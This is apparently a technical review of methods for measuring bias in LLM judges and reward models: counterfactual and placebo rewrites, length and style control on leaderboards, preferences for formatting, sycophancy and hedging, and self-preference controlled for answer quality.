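Another approach is to reduce off-target changes through the instructions given to the rewriter. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, told their rewriters to make "minimal, targeted" changes, to keep the length, style and tone, and to leave mistakes and harmful content as they were unless the attribute required otherwise. Reber and colleagues had to revise their instructions after reading the results, because GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite. In one sample, the original answer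 was a question about what the user meant by "task rabbit", and GPT-4o's more positive version was an explanation of what Task Rabbit is.

In He and colleagues' method, a model first finds the exact words in each answer that show the behavior, and the rewriter then edits around those words. The grades GPT-5-mini gave rose to 9.60 for adding the behavior and 9.32 for removing it, nearly closing the gap between the two. Some of the improvement may come from dropping unclear cases before rewriting. GPT-5-mini was also grading its own edits, though GPT-4.1-mini, another OpenAI model, gave similar grades.

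Even these edits can change two things at once. One answer to "Why are waves always on land?" ended by asking whether there are water waves on the Moon. The rewriter was supposed to add an invitation to specify the type of wave, but it replaced the Moon question with the invitation. The score rose by 2.47 points, whereas removing a similar invitation from a better answer lowered the score by only 0.31. Some of the 2.47-point rise could come from removing the irrelevant Moon question.

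A rewriter told to change very little may fail to change the attribute. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to edit a description of a person so that the model's own prediction of the person's income would flip. The edits worked 97% of the time on average, but only 36% of the time when the instructions asked for the smallest edit. Adding a bulleted list is much easier than finding one's own decision boundary, so rewrites in an audit should succeed more than 36% of the time, but auditors still need to check that the attribute changed.

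Wang and colleagues checked how often the rewrites had the intended attribute, for 17 attributes. For most attributes, more than 95% of the rewrites had it. The worst case was long, multi-sentence bullets, which appeared in 77% of the rewrites and 30% of the originals. Because these rates differ by only 47 percentage points, the average score difference would be roughly half of the true effect. A tester who knows both rates can correct for this.

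### Checking what else changed

Checking that nothing else changed is harder. Wang and colleagues had a model grade each pair for unnecessary edits, and most pairs got 9 or 10 out of 10. They also asked a model that hadn't been told the attribute to guess which one had changed, and it was usually right. This rules out large off-target changes, but a model asked to name the main difference could overlook a small one that occurs in every pair.

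A model's grades may also be less reliable when the edits are large. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether judges would approve passages in which a qualifier had become stronger, for example from "often" to "always". Four models wrongly approved these passages 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the change was part of a broader rewrite. One judge noticed the change, called it minor and approved the passage anyway. Giving the judges a checklist reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. Small edits are therefore useful partly because they are easier to check, and a checker should have specific items to look for, such as numbers, qualifiers and claims.

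Computer code allows a stricter check. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had a model restyle programs, ran the old and new versions on the same test cases, and discarded the 2% whose outputs differed. Prose has no such test, so thirty annotators compared answers before and after a model had replaced two words with synonyms, without knowing which version was which. Across 500 pairs, each judged five times, they showed no significant preference. With 2,500 judgments, a preference of 55 to 45 would probably have been visible.

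Such a result shows that people saw no change in quality, but an evaluator may still respond to some other difference. Mahbub and Feng could not tell the original answer from the altered one even side by side, yet the swaps changed judges' verdicts. They expected the words to hint at authorship, so this effect was their finding. In a test of some other attribute, the same effect would be an error that no human reader could catch.

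Using several rewriters reduces the risk of mistaking one rewriter's unintended changes for an evaluator's bias. Wang and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for their final tests, and found that the score changes were positively correlated between every pair of rewriters. If a bias appears with only one rewriter, that rewriter probably caused it. A bias that appears with all of them is harder to interpret, because models from different companies may make the same unintended changes, such as fixing typos. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that a rewrite changes only the intended attribute.

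### Placebo rewrites

A placebo rewrite changes the wording of an answer without deliberately changing any particular attribute. It shows how much a score moves merely because a model has reworded the text. Yang and colleagues found that their paraphrases flipped medical answers about as often as gender swaps did. They explain that a placebo is necessary because any edit that changes an attribute also changes the words that express it, which statisticians call a compound treatment. A tester could express the same attribute in many other ways, and each might have a different effect.

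Their placebos match the real edit in size. A program calculates the share of words or word pieces that the edit changed, and a model paraphrases the original until it has changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, the program takes the closest paraphrase that doesn't exceed the target. The tester compares the two kinds of edit on the same prompts. Yang and colleagues ran 120 such comparisons on medical triage questions, covering changes of gender and writing style. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all five involved one model's response to more expressive language.

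A test that finds so little might be too weak, so they added controls. After swapping the patient's gender, they asked "Is this patient male?", and the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. When they instead made the patient one year older, four of their five measures showed no significant effect on the answer and the fifth was borderline.

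*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used narrower placebos to test AI reviewers, such as changing American spelling to British. These edits are easy to inspect, but they don't reproduce everything a rewriter does when it adds warmth or structure. A paraphrase comes closer but may change the meaning, and Yang and colleagues note that this would make the placebo effect too large and the test too strict.

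A placebo can also replace the second rewrite. If an answer lacks the attribute, a tester can have the same model rewrite it once to add the attribute and once as a placebo, then compare the two scores. Both versions have been rewritten once, so polish that builds up with each pass is no longer a problem. Wang and colleagues define their pairs in nearly this way, with one rewrite that has the attribute and one that lacks it. To save money, however, they used the original as the version without it, so their tests are single-rewrite comparisons and depend on the edits being small.

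### When the rewriter writes like the judge

Self-preference adds another problem when the rewriter belongs to the judge's own model family, because each rewrite brings some of the judge's style into the text. Suppose a judge gives half a point extra for that style, and a tester uses the same model to add bold text to another company's answers. A single rewrite would make bold text appear to be worth half a point even if the judge ignores it. Double rewriting would estimate the effect as zero, because both versions it compares have the judge's style.

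Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, show how large this advantage can be. They took 2,245 resumes that people wrote before generative AI was common and had several models write their own versions. As evaluators, major models favored their own version over the human one, with bias scores of 67% to 82% after controls for content quality. When the alternative came from another model, the results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 still favored its own versions, with a score of 69% against Llama 3.3 70B and 28% against GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference.

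This suggests that choosing a rewriter from another company only partly solves the problem. It should help with a judge like DeepSeek-V3. But GPT-4o strongly preferred its own text to human text and did not consistently prefer it to other models' text, so it probably favors model-written prose in general. If so, an audit that starts from human answers would need double rewriting or a placebo, whichever rewriter it used.

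Neither method helps when the test is whether the judge prefers its own wording. If a model from the judge's family does the second rewrite, both versions end up in the judge's style, and the difference that the tester wanted to measure disappears. Mahbub and Feng deliberately had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers would sound like the judge. They expected illegitimate self-preference to fall, but it rose, and the judges also became better at picking out their own answers. They conclude that once the styles matched, the judges favored the answer they agreed with. Their human comparison covered only the synonym swaps, so it is also possible that these much larger rewrites made the rivals' answers worse.

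The synonym swaps had the opposite effect. Changing two words in a judge's own answer made the judge less likely to choose it when it was wrong. A style shared by Llama models is unlikely to explain this. Llama-3.3-70B, which was not a judge, picked the synonyms, and three of the five main judges were Llama models. But the effect also appeared with four more judges from Mistral, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai, whose accuracy in these cases rose by 3 to 7 points.

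Mahbub and Feng also gave the same altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. These judges' preferences moved much less, which is evidence that the swaps had not simply damaged the text. The same control can measure how much a rewriter's style raises a judge's scores. Suppose a placebo rewrite by a model from the judge's own family raises the judge's score by 0.6 points and an outside judge's score by 0.2. The extra 0.4 estimates the advantage the judge gives to its own family's style. It should shrink when an unrelated model writes the placebo. If it doesn't, the two judges probably differ in how much they reward polished text.

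## How strongly do length, formatting and style move verdicts?

Leaderboards began correcting for length statistically, without rewriting any answers. They estimate how much length contributed to the verdicts and remove that contribution. They still use this method, but because the data are observational, other differences between the answers can confound the estimate.

### Correcting a win rate for length

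AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a model answers 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this win rate was easy to game by changing the prompt. The baseline model won 22.9% of the time against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

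Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + instruction term

Here Δ is the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the verdicts follow length for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so extra words matter less once an answer is much longer than the baseline's. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate, which estimates how the model would have scored if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

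After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same requests for brevity and detail. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance.

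In this analysis, length mediates the model's effect on the verdict, and the corrected win rate estimates the part of that effect that does not pass through length. The estimate is correct only if the equation has the right form and no unmeasured factor affects both the length and the quality of a model's answers. For example, if a model writes longer answers about subjects it knows well, those answers win because they are better, but the regression attributes the wins to their length.

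Dubois and colleagues exploited this flaw by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The correction then raised the raw win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the bad answers were now exactly the short ones. Penalizing large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

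LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to the site's votes in *Does style matter?* (2024). The votes come from people, so the results describe human voters, not AI judges. The group added length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists as features in the Bradley-Terry regression that produces the ratings. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then normalized. An answer of 40 tokens (word pieces) therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, but one of 520 counts as barely longer than one of 500.

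Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If normalizing gave each feature a standard deviation of one, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%, while the same advantage in bold text would barely change it. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

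When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold, presumably because answers with lists and bold text also tend to be longer. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other attributes the regression includes. LMSYS called its analysis observational and gave step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better, as an example of a confounder it had missed.

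Style control is still in use, and the *FAQ* of Arena, the company that now runs the leaderboard, lists it as one reason for using the Bradley-Terry model. But in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to ordinary ratings by default, because style had different effects there than in chat (LMArena, *Leaderboard Changelog*). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown formatting and loading time.

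In May 2026 Arena added terms to adjust for two more biases. It had begun inserting comparisons into ongoing chats that year, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in those comparisons favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier turns.

### What rewriting changes about the picture

Reber and colleagues compared naive and double-rewrite estimates for several of the best reward models on the RewardBench benchmark, using movie reviews, explanations for lay readers and chatbot answers. Across the models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.

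That may go too far, because double rewriting can underestimate the effect of length, as it may have done for the answer about solid-state drives. But the comparison is good evidence that much of the correlation between length and reward comes from other features of long answers.

The reward model NCSOFT was built to fix several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. It succeeded by the naive measure, but the double-rewrite estimates show less improvement in length bias and suggest that the model may penalize complexity. These findings could be connected. If long answers are usually more complex, a model that penalizes complexity will show a smaller gap between long and short answers in a naive comparison, even if its response to length itself has hardly changed.

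### The same content in two formats

Soumik measured formatting directly with 50 pairs. Each pair gave the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headers, bullets and bold text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for prose, so it runs from −1 to 1. The last column of the table gives the equivalent score for Soumik's 50 pairs of short and padded answers.

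| Judge | Markdown over prose, all topics | Math and reasoning | Creative writing | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly favored Markdown overall, but for creative writing the preference nearly vanished in two of them, and GPT-4o preferred prose. Each topic had only ten questions, so each judge's result on a single topic is a rough estimate. The pattern is plausible because headers and lists help more in a derivation than in a story. Judges may prefer Markdown on technical questions partly because it makes the answers easier to read.

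To check this, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama chose prose on only 3% of the pairs and presumably called the rest ties, which the two humans never did, so its 73% understates its preference. Sixty human verdicts are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but sampling error could hardly explain the 40-point gap between Gemini and the humans.

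The length scores are less certain. With 50 pairs, their standard error can be as large as 0.14, so neither Claude's −0.12 nor GPT-4o's −0.04 is clearly different from zero. The scores also depend on the judge's instructions. When Soumik asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's length score rose to +0.26 and Claude's to +0.06. The same instruction lowered Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, so a prompt that reduces one bias may increase another. All these tests date from April to June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

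Markdown pairs change several formatting elements at once, so they cannot show which one a judge favors. Wang and colleagues tested seven formats separately on Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that then ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2, and pooled the results from their three rewriters. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, the reward model favored only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides to everyday tasks, it also strongly favored lists. An audit on the broad prompts alone would have missed the preference for lists. That preference may not be a bias, since users may well want lists in how-to guides.

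### Reward models that punish length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B. To test the effect of length, they used grade-school math problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had three answers: an incorrect one (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171) and a verbose version of the correct one (477). They measured how often each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. If length did not affect the scores, the two rates would be equal.

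The rates for concise and verbose answers differed significantly for all five models, but not in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa was at chance with concise answers and did much better with verbose ones, so it apparently rewarded length more than correctness. Several newer models did worse with verbose answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected. Some of the drop could also be due to mistakes that Llama-3.1-8B introduced when it wrote the verbose versions, which were nearly three times as long.

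The correlation between reward and length can be misleading. Fein and colleagues include Skywork-V2-8B among the models that overcorrected for length, yet its rewards still had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length across the answers in RewardBench 2. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different prompts. An auditor with only the correlation might try to reduce the reward for length further, which would make the overcorrection on math worse.

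Fein and colleagues also tested how the reward models treat doubt by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When the correct answer began this way, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also rewarded overconfidence, preferring a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

To test for sycophancy, they kept only the questions that a reward model got right on its own, then had the user suggest an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favored agreeing with it from 24% of the time, for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen, to 63% for the DeBERTa model.

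Their last test checked whether reward models give higher rewards to text in the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how probable the text was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 for individual language models. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. This evidence is weaker than the rest because they did not edit the answers. Text typical of a certain model may get higher rewards because that model writes better answers. If reward models do respond to these styles, this is one way an evaluator could come to favor its own model family.

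### Which failures a linear edit fixes

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias from inside the reward model. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and calculates the reward from that list. To find a direction for length, they averaged the hidden states of verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a vector p of length one. For any new answer with hidden state h, they then calculated the reward from

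h − (p · h)p,

which has no component along p.

This method closed most of the reward gap between concise and verbose answers, whether the model had scored longer answers higher or lower. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models and the effect of answer position in three of them.

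The linear edit failed on sycophancy because removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to endorse a user's right answers as well as wrong ones. Fein and colleagues class sensitivity to model style as another problem that a linear edit does not solve. Length and hedging can apparently be adjusted almost independently in these models, whereas agreement with the user overlaps with signals the models use to judge correctness. Even in the easy cases, the edit requires examples with and without the attribute, so it can't remove a bias that nobody has identified.

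### Wrong answers that look good

A judge that favors Markdown when two answers are equally good may still choose a correct plain answer over a wrong formatted one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing attractive wrong answers with plain correct ones. The formatting test added LaTeX equations, step headers and labels to wrong solutions to math problems and left the correct solutions as plain text. The authority test added invented citations and institutions to wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. The verbosity test, also on grade-school math, came from earlier work. Each test had 500 pairs, and the table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer.

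| Judge | Formatting | Verbosity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 94.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 95.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 76.4% | 51.0% |

Formatting rarely led even the weakest judge to prefer a wrong answer. Length misled Gemma more than formatting did, and invented citations misled all three judges. A judge can also get the math wrong, so not all of the errors are due to appearance. Separating the two causes would require measuring the judge's accuracy on the same pairs with both answers in plain form.

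Warning the judge about the bias raised accuracy on authority by 12 to 24 points, but slightly lowered it on formatting for all three judges. Having the judge critique its own verdict worked better against appearance biases, and raised Gemma's accuracy on verbosity from 76.4% to 91.6%. Yin and colleagues also had Claude critique its verdicts for "any systematic bias", without naming one. This raised accuracy on verbosity only from 94.0% to 94.8%, while the critique that named verbosity raised it to 98.6%. But on position and sentiment, the generic critique did at least as well as the specific one.

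### Which figures can be compared

The same judge could have a style bias score of 0.68 and an accuracy of 97.6%, because the first measures its preference between formats when content is equal and the second measures how often it picks the correct answer. Suppose that the judge's log-odds of choosing an answer are a sum of points for correctness and points for format. Without ties, a bias score of 0.68 means that the Markdown version wins 84% of the time when content is equal, so Markdown adds about 1.7 points. If correctness adds 5 points, a wrong answer in Markdown beats a correct one in prose only 3% of the time.

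When one answer is clearly wrong, the tests with attractive wrong answers are the better guide, and their results are fairly reassuring about formatting, at least for math. The same-content scores matter more when correctness doesn't separate the candidates, as on a leaderboard where two models are nearly equal or in training where most sampled answers are correct.

Within either design, judges can be compared with each other because they saw the same pairs, but comparing biases is riskier. Yin and colleagues built the formatting test from math problems and the authority test from questions about common misconceptions, so part of the gap between 97.6% and 78.8% may come from the questions. Soumik's scores for Markdown and length share a scale, but nobody can say how much padding is equivalent to adding headers and bullets. The other figures are in different units. Arena's coefficients are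 changes in the log-odds of a human vote, Reber and colleagues express effects in standard deviations, and Wang and colleagues use points on one reward model's scale.

The direction of an effect is easier to compare than its size. In both designs that held content fixed, formatting moved verdicts, usually toward Markdown or bold text, and the preference varied with the kind of question. The effect of length has no consistent direction. Some evaluators reward padding, some newer reward models penalize it, and at least one judge went from almost no preference to a clear one when its instructions changed. A length correction taken from one evaluator could therefore make another worse, so developers need to measure the effect on the evaluator, instructions and kinds of question they will use.

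## Do judges favor their own answers once quality and difficulty are controlled?

Changing an answer's author usually changes everything in the answer, so researchers measure self-preference by comparing a judge's votes for its own answers with an estimate of how an unbiased judge would vote. The size of the bias they find, and sometimes its direction, depends on that estimate.

### Raw preferences

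In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a human, in both orders and without author names. A model's self-preference score is the average probability it gave to its own summary. All three models favored their own summaries most strongly when the other summary was written by a human.

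Nobody had rated the summaries' quality, so a model might have favored its own because they were better. As indirect evidence against this, Panickssery and colleagues point out that when any two models compare their summaries, the scores they give their own add up to more than 1. If both models judge quality the same way and GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 should give its own 0.3.

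However, one noisy judge can push the sum above 1 even if neither model favors itself. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better than Llama 2's, and GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.9. If Llama 2 chooses at random, it gives its own summaries 0.5, and the sum is 1.4. This is a realistic concern because Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the order changed. Panickssery and colleagues list a control for quality as future work.

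### Answers that a program can check

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) controlled for answer quality by using tasks with checkable answers: math problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers counted a judge's vote for its own answer as legitimate when only that answer was correct.

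When the strong models chose their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On MATH500, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself went to a correct answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

The 97% and the 86% are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose exactly one answer is correct on each of 100 problems, and the judge's own is correct on 95 of them. If the judge votes for itself on all 95 and on four of the other five, 96% of its votes for itself are legitimate, but its rate of illegitimate self-preference, the share of its wrong answers that it votes for, is 80%. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this rate tended to rise with a model's accuracy, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU.

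Even an 86% rate doesn't prove that authorship matters, since a judge that got a problem wrong may misgrade anyone's answer to it.

### Neutral judges as a yardstick

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three other models as neutral judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Let δ be the quality gap between a judge's answer and its rival's, b the judge's bias toward its own answer, and σ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Their measure, the DBG score, is

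DBG = E[σ(δ + b)] − E[σ(δ)].

In practice, self-preference is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the neutral judges give them. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while the neutral judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen underrated itself by about two points. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' judgments would have suggested a slight self-preference in one or both.

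The neutral judges are an imperfect standard. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. A bigger problem is that the formula counts every departure from the neutral verdict as bias. Among Qwen2.5 judges paired with Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score fell from 41.7 points for the 0.5B model to 2.1 for the 14B model, and Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased. But a judge that chose at random could score as high as the 0.5B model without favoring either side. If the 0.5B model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time, a random judge would still pick them 50% of the time, for a DBG score of 42 points.

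### Pairs of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to keep only pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25.

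Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. Let ρ be the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, the model also judged equal pairs written by two other models, one of which served as an arbitrary target. Let ρ₀ be the share of these in which it chose the target both times. The measured bias is

β = ρ − ρ₀.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest value, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Values were significantly positive for eight models and significantly negative for nine.

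Some of these models could barely judge. Only 13 of the 20 picked the better answer at least 80% of the time on pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Of those 13, six favored their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavored them by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. By this measure, then, not all capable judges favor their own answers.

Subtracting ρ₀ doesn't remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. The formula counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. Whenever the judge is consistent, exactly one of the two counts is a hit, so ρ₀ equals half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge likes. If LongCat writes in a style that most judges like, its β would be positive even if it gave no extra credit to its own work. Claude's negative β could likewise mean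 that judges in general dislike its style. Showing the same pairs to other judges would distinguish a judge's bias about its own answers from a style preference that judges share.

The equal-quality labels are based on judgments by GPT-5 and Gemini, although human judgments give the method some support. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult.

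### The Evaluator Quality Baseline

Judges are unreliable on questions they got wrong, a problem that the tests on checkable tasks left open. Roytburg and colleagues address it with a control group. They take a question on which the judge's own answer lost to a rival's, replace the judge's answer with one from another model, called a proxy, that also lost to that rival, and ask the judge again. The question is just as hard as before, but neither answer is now the judge's own.

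Let s(x, A, B) be the probability that the judge votes for A over B on question x. Write o_J for the judge's own answer, o_R for the rival's better answer and o_K for the proxy's. Illegitimate self-preference is the average of s(x, o_J, o_R) over the questions the judge lost. The excess on one question is

Δ(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) − s(x, o_K, o_R).

If several proxies failed the question, the second term is their average. A paired t-test then divides the mean excess by its standard error:

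t = mean(Δ) / √(Var(Δ)/N).

The null hypothesis is that the mean excess is zero or less, so only a clearly positive result counts as self-preference.

Take Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. In 20 cases where its answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it gave its own answer an average probability of 54.1%. The excess over the proxies was 20.0 points, so it must have given their wrong answers 34.1%:

54.1 − 34.1 = 20.0.

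Almost two-thirds of the apparent self-preference therefore remained when the judge had no answer of its own in the pair. The p-value of 0.00037 implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the true excess could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 points. The excess also varied by rival, from 4.9 points against Mistral-7B to 38.8 against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 54.1% is not directly comparable with the 86% that Chen, Wei and colleagues found for the same judge, because they counted verdicts and weighted each rival equally, while Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities.

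### How much is left

Roytburg and colleagues reran the tests of four earlier papers, including those of Panickssery and both Chen groups, on a total of 37,448 pairs. They conclude that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference (not of the pairs or judges) exceeds the baseline. This figure matches the average of the percentages that remain for each combination of judge and dataset, excluding four results on news summaries. Some combinations have a negative excess, which lowers the average. Counting those as zero would raise it to about 15%.

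About half of the combinations still show a statistically significant excess, and about four in ten show an excess of zero or less. The table gives the excess in percentage points for some judges.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.5 | 2.8 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 12.9 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 17.1 | 0.5 | 11.9 |
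| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 10.3 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | 23.3 | 9.0 | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 | 22.9 |

The bias remains mainly in the larger Qwen models and on MMLU and AlpacaEval. It is significant for seven of 11 judges on MMLU and five of eight on AlpacaEval, but only two of 11 on MATH500. The overall figure of 10.4% is therefore a poor guide to any particular judge. Qwen2.5-72B kept 37% of its measured self-preference on MATH500, and Gemma-2-9B kept more than half on AlpacaEval.

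These results also help explain why the two Chen groups disagreed about model size. Larger judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favor their own answers. For AlpacaEval, Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and verdicts that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released. Between the 0.5B and 32B Qwen models, raw illegitimate self-preference fell from 49.8% to 22.3%, but the excess over the proxies rose from −0.2 to 11.9 points. The smallest model favored losing answers about half the time, whoever wrote them, as if choosing at random.

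Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges showed less illegitimate self-preference when they reasoned in writing before the verdict, but this remedy had an inconsistent effect when measured against proxies. Reasoning lowered Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points but raised Qwen2.5-14B's excess on MATH500 from −2.8 to 18.4 points.

### Are the proxies fair comparisons?

A proxy's answer must lose on the same questions as the judge's answer, but it can lose for a different reason. On a math problem, the judge might make a single mistake in the last line, while the proxy makes one in the first. Any sensible grader would find the judge's answer more convincing, but the baseline would count that difference as self-preference.

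This flaw could produce much of the pattern in the table. A strong model's excess will be too high if its wrong answers are usually closer to being right than its proxies' answers. A weak model's wrong answers may usually be further from being right than its proxies' answers, which would make its excess too low or even negative.

Roytburg and colleagues offer three replies. First, a judge's win rate correlates with its proxies' win rate at 0.85, so strong judges tend to get strong proxies. Second, they report that their conclusions hold when they use only proxies that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Third, they report that their conclusions also hold when they use only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy.

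The evidence is stronger for the direction of the bias than for its size. Averaged over the three checkable benchmarks in this analysis, Qwen2.5-72B's excess was 12.8 points with all proxies and 7.9 with either the same-answer or the similar-ability proxies, still at least two standard errors from zero. For Qwen2.5-32B, using only same-answer proxies made almost no difference, but using only similar-ability proxies cut the excess from 11.6 points to 3.9, only one standard error from zero.

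None of these checks controls for the answers' style. If Qwen's wrong answers have tidier formatting than the proxies' wrong answers, any judge might vote for them more often. An outside judge could grade the same answers to measure this. If it also gave Qwen's wrong answers 12 points more than the proxies', only 8 of the 20 points on MATH500 would depend on Qwen being the judge. Style that appeals only to the judge that produced it could instead be part of how self-preference works.

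The negative estimates give reason for caution about subjective tasks in particular. On news summaries, GPT-4's excess was −17.8 points for CNN/DailyMail and −22.8 for XSUM. Its proxies were DeepSeek-V3 and two models with 405 billion parameters, all released more than a year after GPT-4. A summary by one of these models can lose to the rival's and still be much better than GPT-4's losing summary. The estimates therefore don't show that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that knowing only which answer lost is a particular concern when answers are hard to grade.

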